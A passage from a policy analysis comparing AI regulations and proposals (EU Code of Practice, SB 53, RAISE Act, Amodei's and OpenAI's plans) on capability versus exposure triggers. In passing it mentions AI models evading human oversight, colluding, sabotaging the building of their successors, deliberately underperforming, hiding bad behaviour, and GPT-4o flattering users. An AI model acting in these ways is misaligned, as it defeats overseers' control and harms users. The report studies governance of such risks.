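The Code's Safety and Security chapter lists risk sources in groups that come very close to the distinction between hazard and exposure. The list includes 14 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks and evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, including misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness" and colluding with other AI models. Another 13 entries cover affordances and context, including tools, the level of human oversight, the number of business users and end-users, and interactions with other AI systems. Signatories must test for capabilities, propensities and affordances,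 and estimate the probability and severity of harm.

The rule for accepting a risk is narrower. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define "risk tiers" in terms of capabilities. They may add propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics", but the rule does not mention affordances. Signatories must use these tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, they may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

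So the tiers end up based on capability, but when signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must consider everything else they learned in the assessment, including the affordances. They must also leave a safety margin for changes in the sources of risk and explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One lets a few researchers use its model in a sealed environment, while the other lets thousands of agents modify its training code. Both models could be in the same tier for loss of control. The second developer should find it harder to justify the risk, but the Code sets no figure for how much harder and leaves the judgement to the developer.

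The Code also requires tiers to be measurable. That is a fair reason to base them on capability rather than propensity, since Google's training accident showed how badly a measured propensity can mislead. But it is a poor reason to leave out exposure, because a provider can count its users and its own agents more easily than it can measure capability or propensity.

These rules probably would not have covered the flattery in GPT-4o. The Code lists public mental health among the areas where systemic risks may arise, and the update reached enough people. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model can flatter users without them. Under that definition, wide reach can make the impact of such a risk significant, but the risk must still be specific to those capabilities.

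Where the acceptance rule applies, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or recall the model until they are. "Use" includes the signatory's own use, so the rule covers internal deployment. Signatories must also tell the Commission's AI Office if a model's written reasoning becomes harder for people to follow, and must describe the limits of their safeguards. The Code's examples of such limits include training on bad behaviour in a way that makes later cases harder to spot, which is close to what happened in Google's run.

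The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, when the Commission can begin to demand information, gain access to models or order a recall. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A provider does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can have it withdrawn afterwards.

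### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

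A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework in which it explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it then applies. Any covered developer must publish a report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

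"Deploy" means making the model available to somebody outside the company, so internal use does not require one of these reports. For internal use, SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and how it manages the risk that the model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not define "extensively", although the word is the closest thing it has to an exposure threshold.

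SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This excludes nearly every harm in the earlier cases, including the deletion at PocketOS, which was far too small. If a sycophantic chatbot seriously harmed 1,000 people in 1,000 separate conversations, that would presumably not count either, because each incident would have hurt only one person. The single-incident requirement makes the definition badly suited to mild faults that affect very large numbers of people.

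California cannot use SB 53 to stop a release. Its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. A company therefore breaks the law if it deploys a model above a level of risk that its framework rules out, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. But the company writes those promises and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's framework mostly commits the company to describing and assessing misalignment risk, so the attorney general can enforce little else on that subject.

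New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature originally passed, in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That test could have taken exposure into account, because the same model might pose a reasonable risk with a hundred vetted users and an unreasonable one with open access.

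Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and a 2026 amendment removed the prohibition. The act now closely follows SB 53 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers less time to report incidents, generally 72 hours compared with 15 days in California. Neither law allows the state to stop a release solely because the model is too dangerous.

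### Amodei's proposal for federal law

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going considerably further. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlines federal legislation based on five principles.

Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, so the duty would start well before a sale. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine each model, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. "Unacceptable risk" could cover both likelihood and exposure, much as New York's dropped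 prohibition could have.

The other two principles concern the speed of progress. One would stop developers from going ahead with models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The other would impose a waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposed length as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". During that time, developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future models more capable.

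Capability triggers the wait, but the wait restricts exposure by keeping the model from being used to build its successor. The company could still sell the model and let staff use it for other work. Restricting this use is sensible because sabotage or carelessness in building the next model could affect everything that model does. The delay would also give the company time to find faults like those that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed. But the company might learn nothing during the wait. Once it ended, the company could use the model to build its successor even if the evidence had not improved, unless an agency extended the wait or blocked that use.

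Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Under the wording "significantly greater capabilities", a company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that no single step triggered the wait.

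Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that staff can still use the model for safety and security work during those days. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company continues it. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. This suggests that limiting how a company uses a model can slow progress more than starting the next model later, since the company's other research continues in the meantime.

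Lifland supports the assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Lifland would also let the government block models, but expects bitter disputes over its judgements. Instead of Amodei's capability thresholds, Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The cap would limit the amount of research regardless of what the models were like, so nobody would have to estimate how likely they were to misbehave. Lifland also wants a pause and negotiations with China, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

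According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, since a rich company can afford testers and evaluators more easily than a poor one. But Parekh reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups, and the wait would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model. Both points make the plan look less like a way for Anthropic to keep out competitors, though they don't show that its details are right.

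The plan may not become law soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and want to regulate AI, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

### Limits measured by perplexity

Also on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved.

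Altman and Brockman would apply these limits even to a well-behaved model. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that a perfectly aligned AI might still be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On that view, no measurement of propensity, however good, would justify crossing a limit. This resembles the severity-only rule for aircraft software, except that the limits restrict what a developer may build rather than what it may connect.

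The suggested yardstick comes from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. If q is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln q, and perplexity = e^loss

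Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, while the models went from rather unreliable chatbots to systems that did original research.

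One advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that a developer can measure it before the model has any users. It would probably also be hard for a model to underperform deliberately, because the measurement comes before the training that teaches it to pursue tasks. Pachocki would use perplexity alongside other measurements, and companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

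Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Rupture Brief gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses.

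Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the figures. A common set of test texts and an outside examiner would help make the figures comparable and harder to game. The shift towards reinforcement learning is harder to prevent, because a company that obeyed the limit would have a strong reason to seek progress in other ways.

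Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress could continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as it has at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same applied to the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov considers halving the pace the most that a cap could achieve, and is unsure whether the result applies to those companies, especially if they redirected their efforts. Kaplan therefore seems right that some progress would continue under a cap, but the cap could still slow it considerably.

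### More users or more access

The table shows how the opening test applies to each law and proposal, assuming the weights stay the same and the developer has already met its duties for the model as first released.

| | From 1,000 to 100 million users | From chat to unattended control of business systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for systems | No change if the use is the same | New duties if the new use is high-risk, once those rules apply |
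| AI Act, classification of models | Possible designation if the model is below the compute line | Possible designation if the model is below the compute line |
| Code of Practice | New assessment if growth undermines the case for accepting the risk | New assessment likely if the provider adds the tools, less certain if customers do |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None, unless revenue passes $500 million | None, unless it counts as a substantial modification |
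| Amodei's principles | No specific trigger | No specific trigger, except the wait if the work is improving AI models |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | None | None |

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* handles changes in deployment best. Signatories must repeat the full risk assessment when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such reasons include material changes in the model's affordances, such as access to more tools, and in how people use the model or build it into other systems. The Code also treats the same model with different tools as a different version. If a provider turned its chatbot into an always-on agent and this undermined the earlier case, the provider would have to finish the new assessment before offering the agent to customers.

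When customers add the tools themselves, the provider has a reasonable time to respond after it finds out. But it may not find out, as the PocketOS case suggests. The Code does require signatories to monitor the model after release and to state how they assumed people would use it. A provider that assumed customers would approve each step can at least check whether they have started running the model unattended.

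Growth in users alone is a weaker trigger under the Code. A provider that justified its release by citing a small number of testers has to reconsider that justification when the number rises, while a provider that never mentioned user numbers can more easily argue that nothing in its case has changed. The AI Office could close this gap by asking every provider to state the maximum number of users and of unattended agents for which its assessment holds. The Code already requires providers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail, so they would mostly need to add figures.

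In California and New York, the number of users affects a developer's duties indirectly, through revenue. About 2.1 million subscribers paying $20 a month bring in $500 million a year, the threshold for a "large" developer. A fast-growing developer could cross it without changing its model, and would then have to publish a framework. Revenue is a crude measure of reach, since people who use a free service add little to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all passed the threshold long ago, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

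Connecting a model to business systems does not obviously modify the model, so it probably would not require a new report in either state. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides that a modification is substantial, so a company could choose to count new tools or permissions. OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card when it launched its always-on agents, so the extra work is evidently manageable. A less careful company could count only retraining as a modification and publish nothing.

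Liability for harm grows with exposure without anyone having to set a threshold, because a company whose product injures more people faces more claims. Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting to keep this liability in full, so that obeying the new rules would not protect a company that had failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees but adds that liability is not enough on its own. It applies only after the harm, and proving what caused the harm can be very hard, as the lawsuits over GPT-4o show. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

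Incident-reporting duties also depend on exposure, but they apply after an incident has occurred. Under the Code, signatories have two days to report their model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. A provider with 100 million users is likely to file more of these reports than one with 1,000, and the reports may require it to reassess the model.

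The best argument for fixed triggers is that they are predictable. A developer knows its training compute before release, but a product can gain millions of users in a week. A law that required a new assessment at every surge in use would penalise developers for having popular products and create a lot of paperwork. A capability threshold also stays valid as use grows, because more users do not give a model new abilities.

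A law does not need to react to every surge in users. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties, including assessing systemic risks, on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An AI law could similarly set a few widely spaced thresholds, perhaps at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million users, and require a fresh check for common faults such as sycophancy at each one.

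Steps based on the number of users would miss the second change in the test, because an agent that controls a company's systems may have only one user. Usually only the business that grants this control knows about it, so a duty based on control would have to apply to the business as well as the developer. The AI Act already does this for high-risk uses, but its list is based on a system's purpose, not its permissions. The bank from the start of this report would have extra duties if its agent scored loan applicants, but not just because the agent could empty its payment system.
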